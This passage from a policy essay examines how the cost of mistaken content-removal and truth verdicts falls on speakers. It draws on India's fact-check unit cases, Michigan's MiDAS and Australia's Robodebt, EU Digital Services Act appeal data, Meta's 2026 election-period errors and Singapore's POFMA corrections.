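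On 20 September 2024, Chandurkar sided with Patel, and the rule was struck down. Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* quotes his finding that the unit "in a sense is the arbiter in its own cause". He held that being able to sue afterward was not an adequate safeguard. He also objected that the rule left its key terms undefined, treated online publications more harshly than print and would have a chilling effect on platforms. Gupta (2024), comparing the three opinions in *Judgment Matrix*, notes that Chandurkar thought enforcing a "right to truth" went beyond the permitted limits on speech.

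The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the judgment and sent the case to three judges, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Refuses To Stay Bombay High Court Order*. The challengers' lawyers asked who would staff the unit, and the Solicitor General answered, "When we see it, we know it is fake," The Wire reports. But Chief Justice Surya Kant also worried about fake messages about the army, and about putting the whole burden on the state while asking nothing of those who cause the harm. The refusal therefore doesn't show how the court will rule.

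On 22 July 2026, the Supreme Court of India also suspended four related High Court cases, after the government had asked to transfer them (*Union of India v. DigiPub News India Foundation*, 2026). The cases include X's appeal against the Karnataka ruling on Sahyog and a second petition by Kamra, which the Bombay High Court postponed indefinitely on 11 September (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*).

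The Bombay judgment removed only the legal force of the unit's labels. The Press Information Bureau's fact-check unit still operates. According to The Wire, it worked around the clock during Operation Sindoor, India's 2025 military operation against Pakistan, while the authorities blocked about 1,400 web addresses. Its statements can also appear in litigation. A June order of the Delhi High Court (2026), in a case about posts accused of undermining the judiciary, mentions the unit's clarification about a minister's visit. In court, the other side can at least dispute such a statement before an independent judge.

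Software that checked posts against ministry documents would have the same conflict of interest as the unit, and the conflict might be harder to notice because the software would apply the same method to everyone.

### Software that accused benefit claimants

The best evidence of what happens when people have to disprove software's findings comes from welfare. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared the earnings claimants reported with their employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account she had stopped using once she found work. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud. The agency could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take both from her wages and tax refunds.

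By August 2015 the system had made 40,195 fraud findings without any human involvement. The agency later reviewed them and found that 85 percent were wrong. Staff had been involved in another 22,589 findings, and 44 percent of those were still wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran nationally from 2016 to 2019. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office usually had only annual figures, which the software spread evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her average is A$500 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The government asked people to explain such gaps, sometimes with payslips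 from years earlier. If they couldn't, it treated the average as fact and demanded repayment.

In November 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

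| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as evidence | A mismatch between records | Annual income spread evenly over the year |
| Who had to disprove the finding | The claimant | The recipient |
| What fell | 85% of the fully automatic findings | Debts that rested on averaging |
| Who paid first | Claimants, through wages and tax refunds | About 381,000 people, who repaid A$751 million |
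| Who paid in the end | The state: about $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | The state: refunds, A$112 million in compensation and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 |

The comparison with speech is strongest on the burden of proof. Both systems turned a gap in the records into an accusation and treated a person's silence as evidence against her. An official who removes the nurse's post because it contradicts the register, and restores it only if she proves that the machines are idle, does much the same. Better software wouldn't have solved the problem in Australia, because it would have calculated the same average.

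The comparison is weaker on who bears the loss in the end. People who lose money usually find out, and they know how much they lost. Lawyers could combine hundreds of thousands of such claims into one case, and the state could refund each person. A speaker may never learn that an official was behind the removal, and the loss of a post is hard to value in money. Michigan could also recheck old findings against records, whereas someone rechecking old truth verdicts would first have to settle what was true. The welfare cases show that automated findings can be mostly wrong for years, but they don't show that truth classifiers would fail as often.

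### Whether individual hearings can cope with the scale

The Australian case also shows how little an individual hearing can change. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, few people knew about them. The scheme continued for more than two years after his first ruling.

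The law professor Evelyn Douek makes a broader version of this criticism in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argues that lawmakers wrongly picture online moderation as a court that decides one post at a time and corrects its mistakes on appeal. Platforms make far too many decisions to work that way, and the most important choices come earlier, when a company sets thresholds, designs its software and decides how many moderators to hire for each language. Appeals help only the people who complain, and their cases may not be typical. Douek wants regulators to examine whole systems, through published plans, audits and a separation between the staff who enforce the rules and those who handle business or government relations.

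The figures support her point about volume. A fifteen-minute hearing for each of the roughly 30,000 items a day that Meta restricted in India in early 2026 would take about 940 people working eight-hour shifts. Even if Meta could find enough staff, many speakers probably wouldn't take part, since only about a third of the people in Penney's survey said they would contest a mistaken notice.

But most of those restrictions were on copies. The government sent about 1,950 web addresses a day to all platforms combined, and hearings on those would take about 61 people. A hearing that finds an order mistaken before the platform searches for copies protects the copies too. Douek's argument is mainly about companies that enforce their own rules. It is a much weaker reason for a state to skip hearings on its own orders, because the state decides how many to issue.

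In a 2019 Balkinization post, the law professor Martin Husovec agreed that individual complaints can't keep up. He argued that regulators encourage platforms to remove posts with automated tools, while users have to fight mistakes one by one and "cannot scale up or speed up their defense". But he concluded that platforms need equally strong reasons to avoid wrong removals, and that speakers need a quick and credible way to contest them.

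Another reply is that a hearing has value beyond reducing errors. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people shouldn't be induced to give up basic rights, even if a calculation shows they would be better off. On this view, the state owes the nurse an answer even if spending the same money on audits would save more posts. This won't convince somebody who cares only about the number of mistakes. If 10,000 posts came down wrongly and 300 speakers won their hearings, an audit that halved the error rate would have saved 5,000 posts instead of 300.

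However, an auditor who relied on the register would repeat the mistake about the nurse's post. The nurse has seen the machines, and a hearing is one of the few ways she can get that evidence to the agency. Citron's proposal for testing software could work alongside hearings, since testers could use successful complaints to decide where to look. Requiring an agency to re-examine every similar verdict after it loses one hearing would answer much of Douek's objection. In Australia, such a duty could have ended the averaging in 2017.

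## How many errors appeals correct

Unless the state has to go to court, as Maryland's censors did after *Freedman*, a wrong removal stands until the speaker contests it and wins. How many mistakes appeals correct therefore depends on how many speakers try and how many of them succeed. Of N wrong removals,

errors that remain = N × (1 − a × s)

where a is the share of the wrong removals that speakers contest, and s is the share of those contests that succeed.

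Suppose speakers contest 34% of wrong removals (a = 0.34) and win 56% of those challenges (s = 0.56). Out of 10,000 wrong removals, they contest 3,400 and win 1,904, so 8,096 posts stay down. These rates are only illustrative, since they come from two different copyright studies, neither of which covered government verdicts on whether something was true. The 34% is the share of Americans in Penney's survey who said they would contest a mistaken notice, and the 56% is the share of French users' challenges that succeeded.

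| Assumption | a | s | Posts still down, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two survey figures | 0.34 | 0.56 | 8,096 |
| Every contest of a wrong removal succeeds | 0.34 | 1.00 | 6,600 |
| More speakers contest | 0.58 | 0.56 | 6,752 |
| Half of the speakers never learn of the removal | 0.17 | 0.56 | 9,048 |

Even an error-free appeals body would leave 6,600 posts down, because nobody would have appealed their removal. Getting 58 percent of speakers to appeal would help almost as much as making the body error-free, and a clear notice with an appeal button would probably cost less. The last row is closest to the situation in India, where many people never get a proper notice.

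Copies make this worse. Suppose matching software removes the nurse's photograph and 20 copies of it, and the platform restores only the posts whose owners appeal. Based on the survey figures, the platform would restore about four of the 21 posts.

### What French users did

The best evidence of what people do after a real removal comes from a French survey used in *Towards more effectiveness of copyright law on online content sharing platforms* (Mochon, Humbert and colleagues, 2020), a report to the French culture ministry. A third of French internet users over 15 had shared audio or video made by somebody else, and 13 percent of those users had had at least one upload blocked. Of the people with a blocked upload, 58 percent contested the latest block, and 56 percent of those challenges succeeded.

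These shares multiply to 1.4 percent of French internet users, or more than 700,000 people who had been wrongly blocked, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. That total includes only people who contested a block and won. If the blocks that people accepted were wrong just as often, about 500,000 more people were wrongly blocked. People who accepted a block probably had weaker cases on average, since people who upload a whole film usually know they have done so. If the platforms judged the challenges correctly, the true number is between 700,000 and 1.2 million.

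More French users contested than Penney's respondents said they would, perhaps because the French users had actually lost something. The French users were also recalling their own behaviour, and people who contested a block may remember it better than people who accepted one.

The 56 percent probably understates how often appeals reverse wrong blocks, because some of the failed appeals contested correct ones. If 30 of every 100 contested blocks were correct, the platforms reversed 56 of the 70 wrong ones, which makes s 0.8. With that figure and the French contest rate, 5,360 of 10,000 wrong removals would remain.

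### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

If a platform reverses half of the removals that users appeal, it is tempting to conclude that half of its removals are wrong. But users choose which removals to contest, and they can't contest the ones they don't know about. In this invented comparison, both platforms decide every appeal correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
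| Wrong removals | 100 | 400 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 40 | 40 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 40 | 40 |
| Reversal rate among appeals | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate among removals | 10% | 40% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes as the other platform, but its notices are vague, so only one wronged speaker in ten appeals. Comparing their reversal rates would make the two platforms look equally careful.

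The reversal rate is often higher than the error rate, because people who know they broke a rule tend not to appeal. It can also be lower, because a swindler whose account earns money has good reason to appeal every time, while a wrongly flagged nurse may be too busy with work to appeal at all.

If the reversals are right, they give a minimum number of errors. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the European Union appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed 30 percent, or almost 50 million. This figure doesn't include wrong decisions that nobody appealed.

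The same reasoning applies to an agency that defends its takedown orders by noting that courts have overturned only a handful. The number could be low because the agency is accurate, or because it has made sure that few speakers know whom to sue.

### The right to appeal in the European Union

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) gives users three rights that could raise both a and s. Suppose the nurse worked in Lille instead of Karnataka and a platform removed her post as misinformation under its own rules.

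1. **Reasons.** The platform must tell her what it did, on what facts, under which law or rule, whether it used software, and how she can contest the decision.
2. **An internal complaint.** She has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, and the platform can't leave it to software alone.
3. **Out-of-court settlement.** She can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays the body's fees, and she pays nothing or a nominal sum. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform.

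She can also sue. Small companies don't have to offer an internal complaints system or take part in settlement.

If a French authority ordered the removal, the duty to give reasons comes from a different article of the Act, which covers state orders. The authority must explain in the order why the post is illegal, cite the law, identify itself and list the available redress. The platform must give the nurse those reasons and her options for redress by the time it removes the post, unless the authority sets a different time. Indian users can count on much less information about a removal.

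But the internal complaint and the settlement procedure cover decisions that the platform itself makes, and a platform that obeys an order has arguably not made one. Even if a settlement body took the nurse's case, it could only advise the platform, which would still have to obey the order. She would have to challenge the authority under French law, in court or through an administrative complaint.

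An authority can also report the post as any user might, or ask the platform to apply its own rules, as Europol does. The nurse then keeps all three rights. But the platform has to tell her who reported the post only where strictly necessary, so she could win her appeal without learning that a state body had objected to what she wrote.

Nearly all European appeals concern the platforms' private rules. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms. The results below therefore show how well appeals work against companies. There is much less evidence on appeals against state orders.

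### What the settlement bodies found

Nine settlement bodies are certified, and Appeals Centre Europe has the most detailed recent figures. It handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It doesn't take cases about illegal content, and decides only whether a platform followed its own policies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, in which it received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, and it decided 10,285 of them.

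| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform sent no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 71.7% |
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 16.7% |
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 11.6% |

Users won 88 percent of the decisions, but only 59 percent of those in which someone reviewed the content. A default decision means the platform didn't supply the evidence, which is a failure in itself, but it doesn't show that the platform was wrong. Some platforms that defaulted did reply, but they said they couldn't find the content or sent only the text of the user's profile.

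During the centre's first year, YouTube sent it nothing, and a spokesperson defended this by saying the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to Black Belt News Network. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

About two thirds of the centre's decisions on removed posts were defaults. It disagreed with the platform in 52 percent of the nearly 600 cases it could review. Only 12 of the reviewed cases involved misinformation, the category closest to a truth classifier's verdict, and the centre seems to have agreed with the platform in all 12. That is mildly reassuring about the platforms, but the sample is very small. If the centre would normally disagree with one such removal in five, it would still have about a 7 percent chance of agreeing with all 12. The cases also exclude removals that nobody contested,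 and a platform can follow its policy correctly while being wrong about the facts.

The centre also reviewed 310 posts that platforms had left up after somebody reported them as misinformation. It disagreed with the platform in 31 percent of these, compared with 70 percent for posts reported as hate speech.

User Rights, a Berlin body, reports a higher success rate for users. In 2025 it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026, *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*). Much of this, too, reflects missing evidence. Where User Rights needed the restricted content from the platform, it decided 66 percent of cases without enough information, almost always for the user. In cases with a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1 percent of the time.

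Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so all of them stand to gain from a busy settlement system. Users choose which body hears their dispute, and the platform pays, so a body that often sides with users may attract more cases. I know of no evidence that any body has favored users for this reason. According to the European Commission, settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they closed in the first half of 2025.

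Platforms don't always restore a post when the user wins. Eder and colleagues found that the content ended up as User Rights had recommended about 90 percent of the time at TikTok and 13 percent at Meta. Complainants got what they had asked for, either because the platform reversed its decision early or because it carried out a ruling, in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and under 7 percent at Meta's platforms.

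In the earlier example, 1,496 speakers contested a wrong removal and lost their internal appeals. If they all went on to a settlement body, about 1,030 would get their posts back at TikTok's rate and about 105 at Meta's. Very few would go, though. European users lost about 115 million internal appeals in two years, while Appeals Centre Europe received 24,000 disputes in one year, many of them about posts that a platform had left up. The centre, whose *Transparency Report* (2025) called the settlement bodies "Europe's best-kept secret", blames the platforms for not telling people about them.

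### Delay as a cost

The formula counts a post as corrected however late it comes back, even if nobody is still interested. The Appeals Centre took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute. If the nurse posted three days before an election, she would get her answer about two months after the vote.

To account for delay, we can multiply the share of errors reversed by the share of the audience still to come when a post returns. For the Facebook news posts that Goldstein and colleagues studied, about 10 percent of engagement came after the first 30 hours. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 such posts by mistake as soon as they go up, and restores 1,904 of them on appeal 30 hours later. The restored posts get about a tenth of their usual audience, which equals the full audience of about 190 posts. The appeals therefore recover about 2 percent of the lost audience, although they reverse 19 percent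 of the errors.

A long deadline to appeal doesn't help a speaker who needs a quick decision. In October 2026, a week before election day, Instagram suspended a page belonging to Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida. She needed an answer that evening. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the notice gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal.

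### Meta's errors in the 2026 elections

Meta restricted several pages that autumn, including Nixon's, and then said it had done so by mistake. The best documented case is No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. On 17 October, during a day of events to encourage early voting, Instagram suspended the coalition's account at about 1:30 p.m. The public could see the account again at 3:03 p.m., but the organisers couldn't use it until 5:41 p.m., according to the coalition's letter to Meta (No Kings Coalition, 2026).

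Meta apologised the same day and blamed automated systems that react when accounts post, share or comment very often. The coalition answered that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day, Meta's spokesman said instead that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). The second explanation may be accurate, since a company can take a day to find the cause of a fault, but a speaker who is first given the wrong reason is likely to prepare the wrong defence.

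Nixon's page, which her campaign used to reach Latino voters, disappeared during a rally on 27 October and returned after about an hour. Instagram's notice mentioned its rules on "account integrity" but gave no details. Meta later blamed an error in its systems (Wallace 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*).

In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his reach. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. On 15 October the court ordered it to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta then promised, among other things, that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Lula won the runoff ten days after the order. His opponent's campaign also complained of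 unfair treatment, which fits Meta's account of general faults a little better than a plan to help one side. But the electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate.

Nobody alleges that a state order caused any of these restrictions. The No Kings Coalition asked Meta whether the Trump administration had been in contact about the protests, and Meta didn't answer when Legum asked the same question. The question remains open and isn't evidence of an order, but it is plausible, because in 2025 Meta took down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration officers after the Department of Justice asked it to. The 2026 cases don't test a truth classifier either, since the software seems to have been looking for bots, fraud and unusual activity. They do show how quickly a platform can correct a mistake when it wants to.

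No Kings and Nixon, which both had press coverage and thousands of supporters, got their pages back in about an hour to an hour and a half. The coalition said that Meta restored its account "only after intense public backlash". Meta also took down the pages of several gay nightclubs in California and restored them only after politicians and the media got involved, according to The Advocate's *Meta had to be shamed into restoring queer club pages on Facebook* (2026). Users of the Appeals Centre waited an average of 65 days for advice that the platform could ignore.

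Meta's safeguards failed even for a well-known account. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, said that the company's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error (Oversight Board, 2026). It also asked why the coalition wasn't in the programme that guarantees important accounts a human review before Meta acts against them, and warned that wrongly removing political speech before an election could create an "irreversible chill" on political participation. Adding No Kings to the programme would be sensible, but the programme works only if it covers few accounts, so it won't protect ordinary users such as a nurse with 400 followers.

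### Who pays for an appeal

Appeals cost European users little or no money, but they take time. The nurse has to find the form, explain her case in a language the body accepts, gather evidence and wait. This effort is often wasted. User Rights ruled 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible, and about half of the disputes sent to the Appeals Centre were ineligible.

Suppose an appeal takes the nurse 45 minutes, and getting the post back is worth an hour of her time. With a 56 percent chance of success, she can expect to gain about 34 minutes, so she is better off not appealing. But the post might be worth another 20 hours to the families it would have saved a useless journey. If we count them, the expected gain is nearly 12 hours. The nurse does all the work of appealing and other people get most of the benefit, so we should expect too few appeals even from speakers who know their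 rights.

People with more at stake will appeal more often. Brown (2026), in *A technical glitch on Facebook just cost us thousands*, claimed that half of his Senate campaign's Facebook ads in Ohio had stopped for 48 hours, and that he had lost donations and contact with undecided voters. The post was a request for money, so he may have overstated the damage. Still, a campaign that raises most of its online donations through Facebook will spend a day pursuing the company, which few nurses would do.

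Appeals also burden platforms. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 165 million internal appeals in the EU, the work would take about 1,700 full-time staff. If each appeal needed half an hour of checking, as a disputed claim of fact might, it would take about 26,000. Free appeals also attract spammers, and every hopeless appeal delays the honest ones.

The cheap way to handle appeals is to let software answer them. ElHuffPost's *La IA de Meta borró miles de cuentas por error* (2026) reported in July that Meta's AI had wrongly deleted thousands of accounts, and that the owners could appeal only by talking to another AI. More than 66,000 people backed a petition against the practice. Appeals handled only by AI would be hard to reconcile with the EU's rule that platforms can't decide complaints by software alone.

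Software is faster, though, and for news, speed could matter more than accuracy. An automated appeal that corrected 40 percent of wrong removals within a minute would save about 40 percent of the lost audience, while a human one that corrected 80 percent after 30 hours would save about 8 percent. Meta also says that its models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers, Wallace reports. But a second check helps only if it can catch errors the first one missed. If both programs compare the nurse's post with the same out-of-date register, her appeal will fail too. She needs a quick automated answer, followed by a person who is willing to look at her photograph.

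An appeal against a state order costs the speaker the most, because she may need a lawyer and no platform pays her fees. Taxpayers, including the nurse, pay the agency's costs.

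## Ways to move the cost off the speaker

Seven proposals would move some of the cost of a wrong verdict from the speaker to the state, the platform or the company that sold the software. Few governments have tried any of them on false statements. The main exception is Singapore, where ministers order people to post corrections rather than take posts down. Most of the other evidence comes from copyright, private moderation and a laboratory experiment.

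### A court order before removal

The strictest proposal lets a platform leave a post up until a court finds it unlawful. *Design Principles for Intermediary Liability Laws* (van Hoboken and Keller, 2019) describes laws of this kind, which make platforms immune until a court or another public authority tells them that particular content is illegal. Such laws typically make an exception for material that anyone can recognise as illegal and dangerous, such as images of child abuse. For harder cases, lawmakers can create faster court procedures. The *Freedman* rule is milder because it allows a brief restriction while the censor goes to court.

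The state pays to prepare the case and for the judge's time, so agencies have a reason to file only cases they expect to win. An official who has to show a judge evidence about the dialysis machines will probably phone the ward first. India's current volume of orders would keep dozens of judges busy, but agencies would presumably send fewer orders.

Waiting for a court ruling prolongs the harm to victims of a false post. No ordinary court could have ruled on the false name in the Southport case before the riot. Brazil's 2014 internet law generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court held that this protected victims too little and allowed liability after a private notice in many cases, but it kept the court-order rule for defamation.

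The rule can also fail the speaker if the judge hears only from the agency. He may look at the health department's register and sign the order, so the nurse needs notice and a chance to reply. An agency can also avoid the court by asking a platform to apply the platform's own rules. The United States has tried to limit such pressure. *For Meta or Worse* (2026), an episode of the online speech podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech, lists a Reuters report of a settlement that bars agencies from threatening penalties, though they could presumably still make polite requests.

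### The state pays for wrong orders

A government could instead keep the power to order removals and compensate speakers when an order is wrong. This would give the agency a reason to check the classifier's output first, but only if the payments are large enough to make up for the many speakers who never file a claim.

Suppose a wrong removal does 10,000 rupees of harm, and the agency pays that much to every speaker who proves the mistake. If 19 percent of wronged speakers do so, the rate in the earlier illustration, the agency pays only 1,900 rupees per mistake on average. To make it bear the full cost, the law would have to set

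payment per successful claim = harm / share of wronged speakers who succeed

or about 52,600 rupees. Payments that high would also attract doubtful claims. A government could avoid this by having an auditor check a sample of orders and charging the agency for the estimated number of mistakes, whether or not anyone complained.

Taxpayers fund the payment, so an official may hardly notice it unless it comes out of her department's budget. Making her pay personally would get her attention, but it could also stop her from acting against adverts for fake medicine, because she would risk her savings only if she ordered a removal.

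The law would also have to define what counts as a wrong order. If the test is whether the post was lawful, someone who shared the false but harmless tip about salt and migraines would get compensation too. That is consistent, because the state had no right to remove the post, but a minister might find it hard to defend in public.

The closest evidence is from welfare. Michigan and Australia repaid the people their software had wrongly accused only after years of litigation, even though the amounts owed were much easier to calculate than the value of a lost post.

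### Platforms restore lawful posts or pay

German users have got deleted posts restored by suing platforms for breach of contract. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ordered Facebook to restore posts it had deleted as hate speech. The court accepted that a private network may set stricter rules than the law. But it held Facebook's terms invalid because they didn't commit the company to telling users about a removal, giving reasons and reconsidering after the user replied.

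This makes restoration a real remedy, but a platform can satisfy much of the ruling by adding the missing procedure to its terms. It may then be able to delete the same lawful post again under the same rule.

A right to damages would go further by raising the platform's cost of a wrong removal. In the earlier threshold example, damages that covered all the harm would raise the platform's threshold for removal from 29 to 80 percent. Large platforms could afford lawyers to argue these cases, but a small forum might close its comments instead. Spammers, as well as nurses, could sue.

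If a platform must pay damages for following a state order it has to obey, it pays for the state's mistake. If the law exempts state-ordered removals from damages, the nurse gets nothing from the platform. India's Section 79 notices fall somewhere in between, because a platform may formally refuse them. Damages would give it a reason to refuse, but refusing would still risk its safe harbour.

### A deposit that the platform refunds

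Martin Husovec proposed in 2016 that speakers pay a fee to challenge a removal before an outside body. A speaker who won would have her post restored by the platform, which would also refund her and pay the body; otherwise she would lose the fee. The fee would discourage hopeless complaints, and the refund would make good ones cheaper to bring.

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested this with 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The students played in pairs, one as the platform and the other as the creator of a post, although the instructions called them only A and B. The platform had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" took the post down and cost the creator four of her ten tokens. Half the mazes had a solution, so half the posts deserved removal.

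In a game played by 148 students, platforms faced no direct penalty for wrongly removing a post, but each post they wrongly left up added ten percentage points to their risk of losing everything they had earned in five rounds. A creator could pay two tokens to complain, but the complaint reached the platform only a quarter of the time. Of the students, 72 played this version throughout. The other 76 switched halfway to a version in which a creator whose complaint had failed could pay a five-token deposit to go to an outside body. If she was right, she received eight tokens and got back the four she had lost.

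Including the cost of the first complaint, a creator who went to the body ended up five tokens ahead if she won and seven behind if she lost, compared with doing nothing. Going to the body was therefore worthwhile only if she was more than about 58 percent sure of winning.

| Last 15 rounds | Ordinary version | With the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed at first | 30% | 19% |
| Posts wrongly left up at first | 12% | 18% |
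| Removals that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final decisions | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's earnings per round, in tokens | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's earnings per round, in tokens | 7.24 | 8.19 |

Most of the improvement came from creators using the outside body. They used it in 90 of 97 opportunities and won 58 of the cases. The threat of a challenge improved platforms' first decisions only on easy mazes, where they were right 74 percent of the time with the deposit and 61 percent without it. On hard mazes the figures were about the same, at 55 and 56 percent. For a moderator, judging a claim about a distant hospital is like solving a hard maze. The deposit would probably help the nurse get her post back, but it would do little to prevent the removal, and she would lose most of her readers in the meantime.

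In the ordinary version of the experiment, the platforms' error rate rose from 28 percent in the first 15 rounds to 42 percent in the last 15, as they learned that removing posts was safer. Creators learned that complaining was pointless and contested fewer removals. This supports the argument that incentives cause over-removal, since the participants were not motivated by copyright or politics.

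The outside body in the experiment was a computer program that always knew the answer, while a real one would have to find out whether the machines were idle. The experiment also left out news that loses value during a dispute and the people an unlawful post might harm. Leaving out those people matters because platforms left up more posts that deserved removal when the deposit was available, although the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Total earnings were about the same in both versions, but counting the victims' losses would have changed the comparison.

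Deposits also don't help someone who values her post less than the effort of complaining. Fiala and Husovec suggest letting users cheaply pass their cases to charities, which could combine many cases.

The European Union adopted part of the idea. The draft Digital Services Act would have let certified bodies issue binding decisions, with the platform reimbursing users who won. The final Act made the decisions non-binding, and Meta's record with one settlement body suggests that this change matters.

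### Corrections instead of removal

A correction leaves the post online and puts the government's version beside it. Singapore has issued corrections since October 2019 under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), which provides the best evidence in this field on verdicts about truth. Ministers make the verdicts, so this evidence shows what happens after a verdict but not how accurate software would be.

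Singapore's digital ministry says ministers can issue a correction direction when they conclude that someone has communicated a false statement of fact there and that acting is in the public interest (MDDI, 2024). During elections, senior civil servants hold this power instead. The speaker has to post a notice that says the statement is false, links to the government's account, or does both, but doesn't have to edit or delete anything. If she refuses, the government can direct the platform to show a notice to everyone in Singapore who saw the post, or order internet providers to block a website.

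POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 146 correction directions in 92 cases, and 39 directions to platforms to notify users who had seen a falsehood. The law also lets ministers order a speaker to stop communicating a falsehood, or a platform to disable access to a post and, in some cases, to identical copies of it. By that date, ministers had never used either power, though they had issued five orders blocking websites. The government has mostly kept to corrections.

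#### Appealing a correction

A speaker who disagrees with a direction must first ask the minister to cancel it. The direction stays in force while she waits, according to the POFMA Office's *Application Form*. If the minister refuses, the speaker has 14 days to appeal to the High Court. Filing the application costs S$200, plus charges for affidavits, and the first three days of hearing are free. The court normally schedules the hearing for the sixth working day after she has filed her papers and arranged a date, according to Singapore Courts' *Appeals under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*. This is far quicker than the process at Appeals Centre Europe.

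However, the speaker also has to present evidence first. In an early case, a High Court judge put the burden of proof on the government. He reasoned that if the speaker carried it, the minister would win even when neither side produced any evidence, according to The Global Legal Post's *Singapore judge rules burden of proof lies with government*. Another High Court judge disagreed, and the Court of Appeal settled the question in 2021, ruling that speakers must show a reasonable suspicion that the direction is invalid before the government has to answer. The nurse's photograph would probably be enough, but a resident who had only smelled gas near a factory might have nothing to show the court.

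The Court of Appeal held that judges, not ministers, have the final say on whether a statement is false. Mothership (2021) reports that it called the government's contrary argument "untenable". But a direction can stand if just one reasonable reading of a post is false, as long as an appreciable part of its audience would read it that way. The Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, had written of a "rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals losing their jobs. The minister took this as a claim that the number was rising, which was false. The court upheld the correction because many readers would have understood the post that way. It set aside part of another direction because the party's graphic hadn't made the claim that the minister attributed to it. Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* gives both examples.

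The court also held that a correction doesn't restrict free speech, since the speaker can leave the post up and tell readers that she is challenging the direction. The Online Citizen, a news site that also appealed, argued that the law forced it to defame itself. The court's reasoning is stronger for a party with press officers than for a nurse whose neighbours read on her own page that she has spread a falsehood.

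#### Who receives corrections, and what they pay

In *Five years of Pofma*, written for The Straits Times, Goh (2024) counted 163 orders of all kinds. The blogger Alex Tan, The Online Citizen and the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam together received 60 of them. Carol Soon, a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, told Goh that the government generally acted against prominent political figures and activists, although false statements were common elsewhere. She took this as a sign that the government recognised their influence.

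The Online Citizen goes further in *POFMA and the arithmetic of selective truth* (2026), which says that in practice the law is applied according to how vulnerable the target is. It cites nearly 300 AI-generated videos with invented stories about the prime minister's fall from power, which drew millions of views but no directions under the law. The site has an interest in the argument because it is one of the law's main targets, but a sample of comparable falsehoods from friendly and hostile sources could test the claim. Part of the pattern may be innocent, since officials can more easily direct a named politician to post a correction than an anonymous account. But the power to send corrections through platforms exists partly for such cases.

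The government's reply relies on the appeals. According to MDDI (2026), ministers had issued 24 correction directions against The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages. Three were challenged in court, and none was overturned. That is reasonable evidence about those three, but the site may have accepted the other 21 either because they were correct or because contesting them took too much time and money.

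In March 2026 the government directed The Online Citizen to publish a correction notice in The Straits Times as well as online. MDDI argued that falsehoods also reach people offline. The publisher had to pay S$10,400 (about US$7,700) for the advertising space, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Singapore* (2026). If a court later rejected the government's verdict that a statement was false, the speaker would already have paid to publish a mistaken correction. The ministry could easily combine corrections with compensation by refunding the money.

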